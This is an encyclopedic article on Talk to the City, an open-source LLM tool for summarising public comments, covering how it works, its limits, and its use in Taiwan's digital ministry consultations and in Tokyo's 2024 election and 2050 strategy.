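# Talk to the City in use: Taiwan, Japan and elsewhere

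## What Talk to the City is and how it turns comments into a report

Talk to the City is an open-source tool for analysing what many people write or say about a question. The user uploads survey answers, interview transcripts or online comments, and a large language model (a program such as GPT-4 that reads and writes prose) extracts short statements of opinion, called claims. The tool then produces a report, a web page that groups the claims by topic and links each one to the words it came from. The AI Objectives Institute (AOI), a US nonprofit, has developed it since 2023. The tool's users include Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and Takahiro Anno, a candidate for governor of Tokyo in 2024.

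The Australian computer scientist Peter Eckersley founded the AI Objectives Institute (AOI) in 2021 to guide AI development towards human flourishing, according to the software researcher Yasukazu Nishio's *2024-06-14 Cybozu Labs Study Session Lecture Presentation by Yasukazu Nishio* (2024). Eckersley had earlier helped launch Let's Encrypt, a project to make web traffic more secure. He died in 2022, and his colleagues Deger Turan and Brittney Gallagher took over the institute's work. The idea for Talk to the City seems to have been his. Nishio's overview page, *Talk to the City*, quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who recalled that Eckersley conceived the tool while the two were discussing how AI might elicit preferences from large populations. Design work began in February 2023, according to AOI's *Process Card* (2024), a summary for prospective users. In May 2024, after eight months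 of pilot studies, AOI still classed the tool as alpha-stage, meaning it was an early version and changing rapidly.

### Polls, focus groups and broad listening

*How can AI be used to inform policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024), the fullest account of the tool, comes from its makers. It describes a trade-off in how governments and organisations consult people. A large opinion poll reaches thousands but asks narrow, often leading questions, while a focus group draws out detailed views from a handful. It is hard to get detailed views from thousands because a team of people can read only so many long answers. If a language model does the first reading, an organiser can put an open question to a large group and still get through the replies. AOI intends the tool for discussions where nobody yet knows which topics matter most, and where leaders would rather not let their choice of questions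 decide that in advance.

In Japan and Taiwan this kind of work is called broad listening. The term means using technology to gather and make sense of many people's opinions, in contrast to broadcasting, which carries one person's message to many. Nishio says mass communication ran one way because techniques for copying and distributing a message developed long before techniques for condensing thousands of replies. He adds that developers typically train language models to summarise on well-formed texts by one writer, such as a scientific paper with its abstract. Comments by many people, which differ in style and make different points, are another kind of input, and nobody had a settled method for summarising them.

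Polis, an older online survey tool, avoids the difficulty by collecting votes. Participants see short statements, many written by other participants, and mark each one agree, disagree or neutral. The software records these votes as +1, −1 and 0, giving each person a row of numbers, and groups people with similar rows. Nishio gives an example from a Polis survey on same-sex marriage. One statement was that marriage as social recognition and marriage as a tax and social-security status raise separate issues. Overall, 74% agreed, 11% disagreed and 13% were neutral. Agreement was 86% in the group that mostly opposed same-sex marriage and 69% in the group that supported it, which suggested a possible starting point for the two sides.

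Unlike Polis votes, free-text comments don't show what percentage of participants agree with a statement, because someone who doesn't mention a subject may agree, disagree or never have thought about it. But comments can include reasons and experiences, and can raise matters that no one put to a vote. Nishio also notes that Polis participants tire when statements pile up, and that many statements turn out to be unclear or nearly identical. The two methods can be used together, since Talk to the City also accepts Polis data.

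### The topic-tree version

Two quite different programs are called Talk to the City. The one Turan and McKenzie describe builds a tree of topics and subtopics and places claims under them. In their case studies, speech-recognition software transcribed any recordings, and the program then ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo. It works in four steps.

First, the model receives the full text of all the responses and drafts a list of topics and subtopics. Second, it goes through each response again, extracts the main claims, and files each claim with its source passage under a topic and subtopic from the list. Third, it compares the claims within each subtopic and merges equivalent ones, pooling their source passages. Fourth, the software sorts the topics by number of claims, draws interactive charts, and lays out the report as a web page.

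Three invented comments about a town's buses show what happens. Resident A writes: "The last bus leaves at nine and I finish work at ten. The fare is fair, though." Resident B writes: "Run the buses later. And the stop outside the hospital needs a bench." Resident C writes: "Tickets cost too much for students, and there's nowhere to sit at any of the stops." The model might draft three topics (fares, bus stops, timetable), each with one subtopic, and extract six claims. Two of the six, from A and B, amount to the same request for later buses, so the third step merges them. Five remain:

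| Topic and subtopic | Claim | Comments behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fares: ticket price | The current fare is reasonable | A |
| Fares: ticket price | Tickets cost students too much | C |
| Bus stops: seating | The hospital stop needs a bench | B |
| Bus stops: seating | Every stop needs somewhere to sit | C |
| Timetable: evening service | Buses should run later | A, B |

Even this toy case involves judgement. The model turned Resident A's complaint into a request for later buses and dropped the detail about finishing work at ten, which appears only in the linked quotation. It could also have merged the two similar claims about seating, and a reader would then lose the difference between one bench and a bench at every stop. Merging opinions that only partly overlap is an error called conflation. Turan and McKenzie tell users to look for it in particular, because in their closest review they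 found no claims that the model had made up. AOI estimated that up to 10% of the claims in its early reports were redundant or misfiled.

Turan and McKenzie also worry that commercial models, which developers train to avoid offensive output, may soften or skew opinions that are unpopular or widely thought immoral. A consultation needs those opinions reported as people gave them, and this problem is harder to check by reading quotations. They did not measure whether it occurs. They suggest linking every summary to its source, having people write quick summaries of their own for comparison, and asking participants to confirm what the model attributes to them.

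Talk to the City does most of the reading, but the organiser also influences how the report frames the comments. Each step runs on a prompt, a written instruction to the model, which the organiser can edit to set the number of topics, suggest themes, lengthen the quotations or make the merging more aggressive. Turan and McKenzie recommend generating a first list of topics, then telling the model which ones to combine or rename. This makes reports clearer, but it also means that two organisers can publish different reports from the same comments.

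AOI wanted people without technical training to be able to do all this. AOI's *tttc-turbo documentation* is written for an organiser who can upload a spreadsheet and press a button. For those who want to change the process, AOI's *AI Pipeline Engineering Guide #1* shows how to build it from boxes on a screen. One box extracts the topics, and a second uses the topics and the original comments to extract the claims. AOI also designed a way for readers to flag a claim as inaccurate, misfiled or out of place, though only the last option worked when the documentation was written. Some less technical users still found the interface intimidating. AOI estimated in 2024 that processing about a hundred paragraph-long answers usually cost under $10.

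### The scatterplot version

The other program, which AOI called Scatter, draws a map. AOI called the topic-tree program Turbo. Nishio tested both and found that their algorithms had almost nothing in common (*prev Talk to the City Try*). The Japanese projects that Nishio worked on used Scatter.

Scatter extracts claims first and groups them afterwards, whereas the topic tree starts with topics and files claims under them. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo by default, breaks each comment into one or more short claims, guided by a few worked examples in its prompt. A second kind of model then converts each claim into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that claims with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine distance, 1 − (*a*·*b*)/(|*a*||*b*|), which is zero when they point in the same direction and grows as the angle between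 them widens.

A method called UMAP reduces each claim's list of hundreds of numbers to two, keeping neighbours together where possible, so that each claim can be plotted as a dot. The program then divides the dots into groups, picks out the words that are common in one group and rare in the others, and has a language model describe each group. Nishio identifies the grouping method as BERTopic, a package that combines UMAP with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds areas where dots are densely packed.

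In real data, some dots form dense patches and others are scattered between them. According to the working note *pTTTC2024 11 12* (2024), the version then in use forced every opinion into a group, which included all the data but could put unrelated subjects together. When the experimenters kept only the dense patches, they got 79 tight clusters but lost about 90% of the opinions. They judged neither method better in general, which seems right, because someone who wants an overview can accept untidy groups, while someone looking for a precise shared demand may prefer clear clusters that cover only a tenth of the data.

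The axes of the map have no fixed meaning. UMAP is designed to place similar claims near each other, and the map would do this equally well if it were rotated or flipped, so a dot on the right is not more conservative or more favourable than one on the left. Only the nearness of dots is informative, and it reflects similar meaning rather than agreement. In the bus example, "the current fare is reasonable" and "tickets cost students too much" could well appear side by side, because both concern the price of a ticket. The Polis map looks similar, but its dots are people, placed by their votes. Nishio notes in *Polis+TTTC like wide area map* that it uses principal component analysis, a linear method whose axes are the combinations of votes on which participants differ most.

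Some features of a map come from faults in the processing. Users of Scatter noticed small, tight islands far from everything else and wondered which people they represented. Nishio, in *TTTC's "detached island cluster" issue*, found that the islands contained repeated copies of the worked examples from the prompt. He guesses that the model, given a comment with no opinion, sometimes returned an example when it should have returned nothing, and that UMAP then treated the near-identical dots as a dense cluster.

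Nishio still sees an advantage in grouping last. He compares it with the KJ method, in which people write observations on slips of paper and build up groups from the slips. Its inventor, Jiro Kawakita, complained that many users decided on their categories beforehand and then sorted the slips into them. A machine that groups by similarity doesn't start with categories. The topic tree partly avoids the problem too, because the model drafts its topics from the comments, but if that first draft misses a subject, claims about it will have no matching topic. Nishio left it to later work to compare machine grouping with people using the KJ method on the same data.

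### The current version

In late 2024 the AI Objectives Institute listed two code repositories for the tool on GitHub, an older one last updated that August and a newer one called tttc-light-js. The newer repository's introduction, the AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, describes a hosted service that still sorts claims into a tree of topics and subtopics. An organiser supplies a spreadsheet with three columns (an identifier, the participant's name and the comment). According to GainForest's *Talk to the City*, an outside group's copy of the same code, processing takes between 30 seconds and 15 minutes, and the organiser can edit separate instructions for drafting topics, extracting claims and removing duplicates. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still counted the tool among current platforms for mass deliberation in May 2026.

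### What the counts measure

The numbers in a report measure how often a subject came up among the people who took part, though they are easy to mistake for poll results. In the bus example, fares top the list with two claims, but those claims contradict each other, so the count measures attention to fares rather than support for any position. Later buses come last with one claim, although two of the three residents wanted them, because merging turned two statements into one. AOI's reports also give the number of respondents who discussed each topic, which corrects for merging and for participants who make many claims about the same topic.

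Talk to the City does not correct for who took part. People who work late have more reason than others to answer a question about buses, and residents who are content with the service may not answer at all. A view held by two out of three commenters could be held by two-thirds of the town or by very few residents. Finding out would require a poll, which asks a representative sample the same question. Turan and McKenzie overreach when they credit the tool with "clear, unbiased representations of public sentiment" in Taiwan, because even a fair summary of the comments gives no information about people who didn't take part.

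AOI's own process card lists three assumptions that must hold for the method to work: that organisers can reach a sufficiently representative sample of their population, that they can define the subject clearly enough to get useful answers, and that readers take the results as "accurate but not precise". The first is the hardest to meet, and the software does not help with it. AOI also rules out using Talk to the City for secure or identity-checked voting, or for analysing complex quantitative data. By design, it gives participants little room to answer one another, so organisers who want people to reconsider their views in light of others' have to arrange that discussion separately.

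## Taiwan: the generative AI consultation and the 2023 AI Assembly workshops

In 2023 AOI worked with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) on two sets of public discussions about AI: the ministry's own consultation on generative AI, and a series of workshops led by the Taiwan AI Academy, an educational foundation. The workshops produced much more text for Talk to the City to process than the consultation did.

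The ministry opened in August 2022. Audrey Tang, its minister at the time, described it in *Speech at LSE IDEAS* as one ministry responsible for democratic participation, the digital industry and cybersecurity. Tang calls herself a civic hacker, spent eight years in government and is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, according to MIT Solve's *The Solve Effect* (2026).

Taiwan already had a decade of experience with online consultation. In 2014 volunteers from g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, helped start vTaiwan, a process for involving the public in policy. Its best-known case came a year later, when taxi drivers, Uber users and others voted on Polis about how to regulate ride-sharing. A Japanese note, *AOIのTTTCページにAudrey Tangのコメントがある* (2024), reproduces an endorsement that Tang later wrote for AOI's website. Tang wrote that g0v could not have interviewed a small cross-section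 of the public in 2014 and combined their ideas without losing nuance, but that Talk to the City had cut that cost to "essentially zero". At most, this is true of the computing, because the Taiwanese projects still needed people to recruit participants, lead the discussions and prepare the transcripts.

### How AOI came to work with the ministry

In May 2023 moda joined Alignment Assemblies, a project of the Collective Intelligence Project, an international nonprofit. According to moda's *Alignment Assemblies*, the aim was to find out what the public needed and feared from AI and to pass this on to policymakers and developers. AOI joined as a technical partner. In September, in *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*, Tang showed an online audience a Talk to the City site that summarised and translated the opinions from a Polis consultation. The site also had a chatroom where visitors could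 question a simulated spokesperson for each group of opinions.

AOI was more cautious about the chatroom than the minister was. In *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, a moda meeting transcript that seems to date from that autumn, AOI's Deger Turan said such a chatbot would "probably not" represent a community accurately. He wanted to keep the feature in a separate repository for experiments, because people who distrusted a talking AI might otherwise reject the reports too.

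Loading data into the tool took so much expertise that only large organisations could start a consultation. Tang wanted any public servant to be able to use it "like Google Forms". Turan proposed that users upload a spreadsheet, which is how the current version works. Tang also wanted ministry staff to try the tool on their own internal conversations first, so that they would understand its limits before consulting the public.

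At a second meeting, which moda published as *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, Tang explained that government guidelines barred officials from feeding public comments directly into a generative AI system that had not passed an evaluation. The ministry was looking into running the tool with a model hosted on its own computers, though Tang doubted that the model it had was good enough. The rule may partly explain why AOI made the first Taiwanese report itself, from data that moda had already released.

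### The generative AI consultation

The consultation began on Polis in July 2023. By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements, according to moda's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*. Participants voted on an average of about 21 statements each, or a sixth of the total. Agreement was high on several statements. Of the 145 people who voted on whether AI-generated content should name its sources, 95% agreed, and 92% of 166 agreed that public servants should be trained before using AI at work. Opinion was divided on whether people exaggerate the dangers of new technology (55% agreed and 34% disagreed). It also seems to have been divided on whether government use of AI is trustworthy. moda's English page gives 36% agreement and 5% disagreement, but the Chinese text in a working draft, *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, gives 35% disagreement. The higher figure is more likely right,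 since moda listed the statement among the most divisive.

AOI turned the open data from this vote into a report in English and Mandarin, which moda embedded at the top of its results page. *Democratizing AI* (Huang, 2023), a speech by a moda official, explained that the tool sorted the statements and voting results into themes. Polis had already grouped the voters, and Talk to the City also grouped the statements by subject. That could make the results easier to browse, but it hardly tested the tool's main purpose, because one person can read 126 short statements in a few minutes.

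Day-long workshops followed in Taipei on 26 August and Tainan on 2 September. Facilitators from National Chengchi University chose six topics, including misinformation, intellectual property and the government's own use of AI, based on the Polis results and other research. They opened with a short play about office workers and schoolchildren who use AI, and then led discussions at six tables. Participants considered the benefits and risks in the first round and proposed policies in the second. Their proposals included labels on AI-generated work and regular public hearings.

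Talk to the City was apparently not used to analyse these discussions. Tang told AOI that the ministry had video of both workshops but no way to import it into the tool, and an aide promised to hand over the files. University staff used other software to transcribe and summarise the notes. According to National Chengchi University's *International College of Innovation Participates in 'Democratizing AI Futures' Social Dialogue* (2023), they found that the Taipei workshop concentrated on ethical problems, while people in Tainan talked more about practical uses and whether the law could keep up.

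The 95 participants were not representative of Taiwan's population. Most had volunteered after entering moda's Ideathon, a competition for ideas about the future, and the organisers invited experts to join them. More than 60% worked in digital technology or design, about 40% were under 30, and 61% were men. moda acknowledges this and suggests a more varied group for future events. Yet on the same page it calls the participants' views a sufficient "legitimate foundation" for national governance, a much stronger claim than such a group can support. The online vote had a similar weakness, since Huang described it as a way to collect the views of Ideathon participants.

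### Reports on same-sex marriage and presidential candidates

Turan and McKenzie also mention two smaller Taiwanese uses. The first is a report on same-sex marriage, which they call a large-scale policy consultation, though it may have been a trial on old comments. At the second meeting with AOI, Isabel Hou, a lawyer who was planning the AI Academy's workshops, said a colleague had roughly two-year-old comments on the subject from Join, the government's participation website, and intended to use them to see what a Talk to the City report would look like.

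In the second use, before the 2024 presidential election, the tool summarised past interviews with the Kuomintang and Democratic Progressive Party candidates so that readers could browse each candidate's positions by topic. Turan and McKenzie do not say how many people read either set of reports or what they thought of them.

### The AI Assembly workshops

The AI Academy's project, AI Assembly, came closer to what AOI had designed the tool for. Taiwanese ministries usually consult people through public hearings, which are fairly open but seldom affect policy, or through "listening sessions", which only invited people can attend. The Academy wanted a more open discussion with a detailed record. According to Turan and McKenzie, the Academy held five workshops in 2023, with more than 400 participants, and collected over 2,000 opinions. The workshops covered the development of large language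 models in Taiwan, medical data, data sharing, education, and Web3 (internet services built on blockchains).

The process had five phases, and Talk to the City entered only in the last.

1. The organisers interviewed experts to settle the questions for each workshop. Hou expected to have four or five hours of interviews for the one on language models.
2. Participants received reading material, so that they would start with some common knowledge.
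3. The workshops took place, in formats that varied with the group. People discussed language models in small groups. For Web3 the organisers used a "fishbowl", in which a few people talk in the middle and anyone in the audience can join them.
4. Software transcribed the discussions, and GPT-4 summarised them. The team sorted the opinions under five questions that came from the expert interviews, and GPT-4 then sorted them more finely.
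5. The team summarised the opinions for publication online. It used Polis, Talk to the City and its own reading.

*人工智慧共識協作工作坊*, a page by the facilitators, gives the programmes of two workshops. At Kaohsiung Medical University on 17 November, participants heard two short talks, spent 40 minutes imagining medical care in five years, and then discussed its opportunities and problems for an hour and a half. In Taipei on 10 December, at a workshop moda co-organised, a group listed its worries about AI, looked for Web3 solutions, and spent half an hour discussing whether they would work. The Taipei workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The organisers also removed speakers' names from the opinions they collected.

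It is unclear what text the tool received. Turan and McKenzie write that it analysed the full discussions, but in their outline of the process GPT-4 had already condensed the transcripts in the previous phase. Each claim in the report links to its source text, so readers can check it against what a participant said if the tool used the transcripts, but may find only GPT-4's paraphrase if it used the summaries.

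### What the report added

The report had a main topic for each workshop subject. It also had topics that no workshop had been about, such as "Society and Culture" and "Individuals and Society", which gathered concerns from several workshops. Turan and McKenzie consider this one of the tool's two main benefits here. They expect a human author would have organised the report around the five official subjects and missed what those subjects had in common.

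That is plausible, but they did not test it. Hou had planned a test. At the second meeting she said the facilitators would write their own report, the team would publish it beside the Talk to the City report, and participants would come back to comment on both. Turan and McKenzie report no such comparison. The new headings are also very broad, and a model might produce "Society and Culture" from almost any long discussion of AI. Turan and McKenzie quote none of the claims under those headings, so their account does not show whether the report revealed anything the organisers did not know.

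The other benefit was context. Staff from moda and AOI interviewed several users with experience of other online consultation tools, who agreed that the report conveyed the background and nuance of the issues better than earlier tools had. One member of Taiwan's civic technology community said it could help people understand an issue in more philosophical depth, whereas Polis was more like a poll and showed what particular groups preferred. Others thought that the summaries were less biased than those an opinionated person might write, and that people who had missed the workshops or had no technical background could follow the discussion.

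These interviews are weak evidence. The tool's developer and its government partner conducted them, and Turan and McKenzie give neither the number of users nor the questions. The users were also partly predicting when they said the report would suit non-technical readers, since the interviewers had chosen people who already knew such tools. Still, the contrast with Polis is believable, since Polis votes don't include reasons. AOI noticed the same difference among its own projects, where short written answers led to thinner reports than these long discussions did.

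### Length, clarity and a false merger

The report was hard to skim. Under the topic "Future Prospects and Challenges", for example, it had subtopics called "Workshop and Discussion" and "Workshop Experience". A reader could not tell from the names that the first covered what the workshops might achieve and the second how it felt to attend them. AOI had set a limit of ten subtopics per topic, and the model reached it.

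A lower limit would have shortened the report but made conflation more likely, because each heading would have been broader. Turan and McKenzie give an example from one version of the report. One participant asked whether smart wheelchairs would reduce the number of times patients come to the hospital. Another asked whether technology would reduce the number of people who accompany patients there, which Turan and McKenzie interpret as a question about social visits. The model merged the two into a claim that technology might reduce how often caregivers visit the hospital, losing the first participant's point about patients' own trips. The difference would matter to a hospital manager, because fewer trips could be convenient for patients, but fewer companions could leave them lonelier.

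Tang had argued at the second meeting that an inexact paraphrase can be useful because it may make an idea understandable to people on the other side, even if the speaker only just accepts the new wording. This argument holds when the speaker still recognises the idea, but the participant who asked about wheelchairs probably would not.

AOI kept the long version because its readers did not need a brief summary. It also considered a separate report for each workshop. These would have been shorter and mixed fewer subjects, but they would have hidden the themes that ran across the workshops, and AOI valued those themes most. The number of workshops the report covered is uncertain. Turan and McKenzie list five, but when they explain the decision to publish a single report, they write that it covers "all four AI Assemblies".

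### Effects on policy

At the second meeting, the moda official Wendy Hsueh said that a public discussion has to be linked back to government policy, or it becomes "an invalid discussion". Tang agreed that some institution needed to act on the results, though the groups involved might at least come to trust each other more. Taiwan's cabinet was then drafting a basic law on AI, and Jia-Wei Cui of vTaiwan hoped to hold a public discussion of the draft and analyse the results with Talk to the City.

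None of the published accounts identifies a law, regulation or budget that changed because of a Talk to the City report. On the generative AI consultation, moda wrote that any tangible effect on policy was "yet to be determined". Turan and McKenzie conclude that the AI Assembly work brought more voices into the discussion and improved understanding, but name no decision it influenced. The clearest practical use of the consultation was in AI development. Tang told AOI that the ministry was using transcripts of the Taipei and Tainan workshops to align TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model, with the norms participants had discussed. People produced those transcripts by carefully going through the recordings, without relying on Talk to the City.

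In 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) commissioned another online discussion, this one about using AI to protect information integrity. The ministry said the results would provide "important references" for AI policy. But according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, the results came from an opinion survey, so any influence they had would reveal little about Talk to the City. The accounts of the tool's use in Taiwan date from 2023 and 2024 and document no use there in 2025 or 2026.

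## Japan: Takahiro Anno's 2024 campaign and the Tokyo government's consultation

Japanese programmers heard about Talk to the City from people around Audrey Tang. Within eight months of their first test, Takahiro Anno's campaign for governor of Tokyo and then the Tokyo Metropolitan Government had used it. The government says it reorganised its long-term strategy based on the results, a more definite effect than any recorded in Taiwan. Most details of the early uses come from Hirokazu Nishio (sometimes "Yasukazu" in machine translations), who tested the tool and then joined Anno's team, so he was often describing his own work.

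### A test on copyright comments

In December 2023 Nishio saw Tang present a system at a conference in Seoul, and Gisele Chou, one of his Taiwanese contacts, told him it was Talk to the City. He did not try it for months. He recalls watching someone else try the topic-tree version and thinking it looked like too much trouble.

Takahiro Anno gave Nishio a reason to try Talk to the City. Anno wrote to him on 13 May 2024 after reading the Japanese translation of *Plurality*, a book by Tang and the economist Glen Weyl about technology for cooperation. Nishio introduced Anno to Haruyuki Seki of Code for Japan, a civic technology group, and Seki brought up Talk to the City after the three met on 23 May. Anno wondered whether it could handle text collected during a campaign. He also wanted it applied to the public's comments on AI and copyright. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs had received about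 20,000 of them, by his recollection.

Nishio ran the scatterplot version on 30 or 31 May (his notes give both dates). His *TTTC*, a note on the test, reports that the tool extracted 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people, or about three each. If Anno's figure was right, the test covered roughly a tenth of the comments. Anno responded that language models were very good at conveying the whole of a discussion from a large amount of text, and that people should use them more on public comments. Seki showed the map in a talk at an AI conference on 31 May. In July AOI ran comments from the same consultation through the topic-tree version.

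Nishio's account of the test includes no comparison between the program's map and a person's reading of the comments. The test showed that the program could process a large body of Japanese opinion and produce a map that interested the people who saw it, but not that the map was a good summary.

### What the campaign put into the tool

Anno was a 33-year-old AI engineer, entrepreneur and science-fiction writer running without a party's backing. When he announced his candidacy on 6 June, he said that candidates had always used election periods to broadcast their own views, and that he wanted to use this one for broad listening. Nishio records that Anno also promised to release the campaign's software as open source after the election and proposed using My Number, the national identity system, to ensure one vote per person in online votes. Tang, whom Anno had consulted, praised the combination.

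The campaign collected public posts on X with the hashtag #TOKYOAI. Its first Talk to the City report, on 12 June, grouped people's reactions to Anno's candidacy. Anno said it gave him a more concrete picture of what interested and worried people about him, though the reactions came from people who had already noticed him and concerned him more than Tokyo. According to Nishio, in *Broad Listening, TTTC, Digital Democracy, and Plurality*, a second report on 15 June covered issues and questions under discussion in the Tokyo Metropolitan Assembly, which a newcomer to city politics would have needed to learn quickly.

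The documented changes to Anno's manifesto came through GitHub, a website where programmers propose and review changes to one another's code, rather than through Talk to the City. Anno posted the text there and invited anyone to edit it. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, count 87 accepted suggestions, some of them technical corrections. When they asked Anno for a meaningful example, he named a July 2024 proposal to fund vaccination of pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus that is dangerous to infants. The person who suggested it could see the change in the manifesto a day later. Schneier and Sanders add that Japan has since adopted the policy, but they do not say that the manifesto influenced that decision.

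"AI Anno", an avatar trained on Anno's manifesto, mainly explained his policies. It answered 8,600 questions during a 17-day livestream. Nishio saw that viewers' comments on the stream could also go into Talk to the City. *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election* (Nishio, 2024) mentions Polis only in connection with an essay on how voting tools might affect democracy. The digest lists articles on every manifesto change between versions 1.0 and 2.0, and on how GitHub made rapid updates possible. It also lists two articles about Talk to the City, one technical and one by a social media researcher, but connects neither with a change in policy. A campaign worker may well have read a Talk to the City report and then proposed a change on GitHub, but the digest records no such case.

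Anno finished fifth of 56 candidates with 154,638 votes, or 2.3%. Nishio says this was the most votes ever won in a Tokyo governor's election by a candidate in their thirties, and also the most by a candidate with neither a supporting organisation nor experience in elected office. There is no way to tell how much Talk to the City contributed. The avatar and the open manifesto also drew attention, and news coverage that Nishio collected in *anno2024* describes the team's effort to put up posters on Tokyo's 14,000 election boards.

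### Tokyo in the 2050s

Governor Yuriko Koike won the election. On 13 November 2024, Anno, her former opponent, became an adviser to GovTech Tokyo, a body the metropolitan government funds to support public digital services. According to the slides for Koike's press conference of 22 November, his job was to advise on using AI to gather opinions. That day the government asked the public what they wanted Tokyo to be like in the 2050s. People could answer with a hashtag on X, a Google form, an email or a letter. Koike told the assembly that she hoped to use broad listening in many areas of government and that this consultation would be the test.

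The government had received 11,388 comments by 12 December, and Governor Yuriko Koike's slides for her 13 December press conference included some of them. A child under ten wanted shoes that float in the air, and a man in his fifties wanted Japanese companies to have another golden age like the postwar boom. Citing the popular response, the government extended the deadline from 13 to 20 December and added a second hashtag that meant roughly "tell Yuriko". The final total was 27,915, so more than half the comments arrived after 12 December, unless the earlier count left out comments that officials had not yet processed.

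According to Nishio's *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*, the software extracted 12,102 points from 11,622 comments for an interim map. That is just over one point per comment, compared with three per person in the copyright test. Many people had apparently answered with a single wish. A planner can learn from such comments which subjects people care about, but they contain few of the reasons that free text is supposed to supply.

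Nishio names Talk to the City as one of the methods behind the analysis. GovTech Tokyo published a technical account of the work. It also has a code repository with the same name as AOI's older one, talk-to-the-city-reports, so it seems to have run its own copy of AOI's code. The Japanese version of Nishio's page, *シン東京2050ブロードリスニング*, links to notes on changing the interface, highlighting search results and combining the map with respondents' attributes.

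### What changed in the strategy

The government published its draft strategy on 31 January 2025. It explained how it had used the comments in *ブロードリスニングによって集まった意見について* (Tokyo Metropolitan Government, 2025), whose title means "On the opinions gathered through broad listening". The previous strategy had 21 numbered policy fields and the draft has 28. The government says it revised the fields on the basis of the analysis, dividing several of them and giving them plainer names. These are some of the changes, with examples of what people had asked for:

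| Old field | New fields | Requests in the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Children's smiles | Children; child-rearing | Safe playgrounds, help with the cost of raising a family |
| Growing and developing | Education; young people | Free tuition, a city where the young feel hopeful |
| Culture and entertainment | Culture and entertainment; tourism | Care for old traditions, more attractions for visitors, less crowding |
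| Urban functions | Town planning and housing; infrastructure and transport | Detached houses, flying cars, an end to packed trains |
| Safety and security | Urban resilience; disaster preparedness; neighbourhood safety; medical care | Buried power lines, less crime, remote medical consultations |

Tourism is Nishio's favourite example. He was surprised that the city's earlier strategies had no category for it. In the analysis, many comments about tourism appeared next to those on culture, so the government made a separate field for them. Some people hoped Tokyo would attract more visitors, while others complained that foreign tourists were crowding the city and wanted a review of what they pay. The analysis did not settle how many tourists Tokyo should aim for.

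This is good evidence of an effect, because the government states it in an official document and describes the old and new fields side by side. The size of the effect is less clear. According to the same document, officials also considered which areas they needed to strengthen to solve social problems, so the comments were not the only reason for the new fields. The draft came only six weeks after the deadline, and officials had probably written much of the strategy already. The document lists related policies beside each group of comments without indicating which existed before the consultation. For example, it lists a supplementary budget beside complaints about prices and rents, but the government does not claim there that the complaints led to any spending.

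Officials also limited what the comments could affect by excluding matters outside the metropolitan government's powers, such as the electoral system and national taxes. The document calls the participants *tomin* (residents of Tokyo), but a footnote defines the term to include everyone who sent a comment, wherever they lived.

The city then held an ordinary round of public comment on the finished draft, from 31 January to 3 March. It received 261 submissions containing 582 opinions, according to the government's published results. The first consultation had drawn about a hundred times as many responses, though it is much easier to describe the future one would like than to comment on a long policy document. One advantage of the ordinary round was that officials published replies to specific requests. When someone asked for a metropolitan children's centre in Tama, the western part of Tokyo,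 officials replied only that they would bear the opinion in mind. The person could still see that an official had dealt with the request, which a summary of a whole group of comments does not show.

### Kouchou AI and the spread of broad listening

Anno launched Digital Democracy 2030, a politically neutral project funded by philanthropy, on 16 January 2025. *Digital Democracy 2030 Study Group* (2025) gives its aims as a participatory policy process like Taiwan's and a way to make diverse opinions visible, including those of people who usually go unheard. In *デジタル民主主義2.0に関する取組紹介*, his slides for a government panel, Anno proposed three open-source products: an improved broad listening tool, a platform for large-scale deliberation, and a dashboard of political funds. He cited Tokyo's strategy and Nippon Television's news coverage as successful uses of Talk to the City, and said he hoped other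 politicians and local governments would adopt the improved tool.

That tool, Kouchou AI (広聴AI, from the words for "broad" and "listen"), is a derivative of Talk to the City that appeared in March 2025. Nishio, in *public information AI*, says it uses part of AOI's work and adds two features. Readers can move from large groups of opinions to smaller ones within them, and an algorithm can pick out the densest groups. The second feature addresses the problem of scattered dots that Nishio and others had found in the scatterplot. Someone who cannot program can upload a spreadsheet and adjust settings on a management page, although installation still requires Docker, a system for packaging software. The developers also planned a function for analysing public comments and a defence against people who flood a consultation with submissions. They said they were adapting the tool to the practices of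 Japanese local governments and politicians, but their announcement names no municipality that had adopted it.

Tang has gone further, saying that Japan's ruling party and its two largest opposition parties were all using broad listening. The statement is undated, though it must have come after Anno's appointment in Tokyo, and Tang names neither the parties' projects nor their software. Tang also describes broad listening there as group deliberation in which people respond to one another's ideas. Talk to the City does not provide this, so even if the statement is accurate, it is poor evidence that the parties used AOI's tool or Kouchou AI. Schneier and Sanders do document another party borrowing from Anno's, but the tool it borrowed has little to do with listening. The Democratic Party for the People launched its own version of the Action Board, which organises supporters by awarding volunteers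 points for putting up posters or sharing messages.

Anno founded his party, Team Mirai ("Team Future"), in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house that July. In February 2026 it won 11 seats in the lower house, more than twice its target of five, according to HuffPost Korea's interview with Anno (2026). The party still practices broad listening, mostly through other software. Its AI Interview app asks people follow-up questions about their opinions, which should produce fuller answers than a box on a form. By 7 December 2025 it had conducted more than 8,200 interviews on about 15 topics. For a bill to reduce the size of parliament, a language model condensed over 36,000 messages into 13 findings with links to individual interviews. This resembles a Talk to the City report, but Schneier and Sanders trace the app to Anno's GitHub manifesto and mention no AOI code in it.

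The party also built Idobata, a chatbot that turns a conversation into a proposed change on GitHub, which let many more people make suggestions. The first version of the party's manifesto drew about 9,700 suggestions, 98% of them through the chatbot. The party accepted 348, of which 190 came through the chatbot, about 2% of the suggestions made that way. The other 158 were most of the roughly 200 that people made directly, perhaps because people who could already use GitHub wrote more precise proposals.

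### Missing voices

As in Taiwan, the people who took part may not be typical of the public, and a silent majority may hold other views. Anno acknowledged to Schneier and Sanders that the users may be self-selected and that the AI may give an incomplete or slanted picture of what they said. But he says he uses the tools to find out what range of views exists, not to count votes, and decides for himself which proposals to accept.

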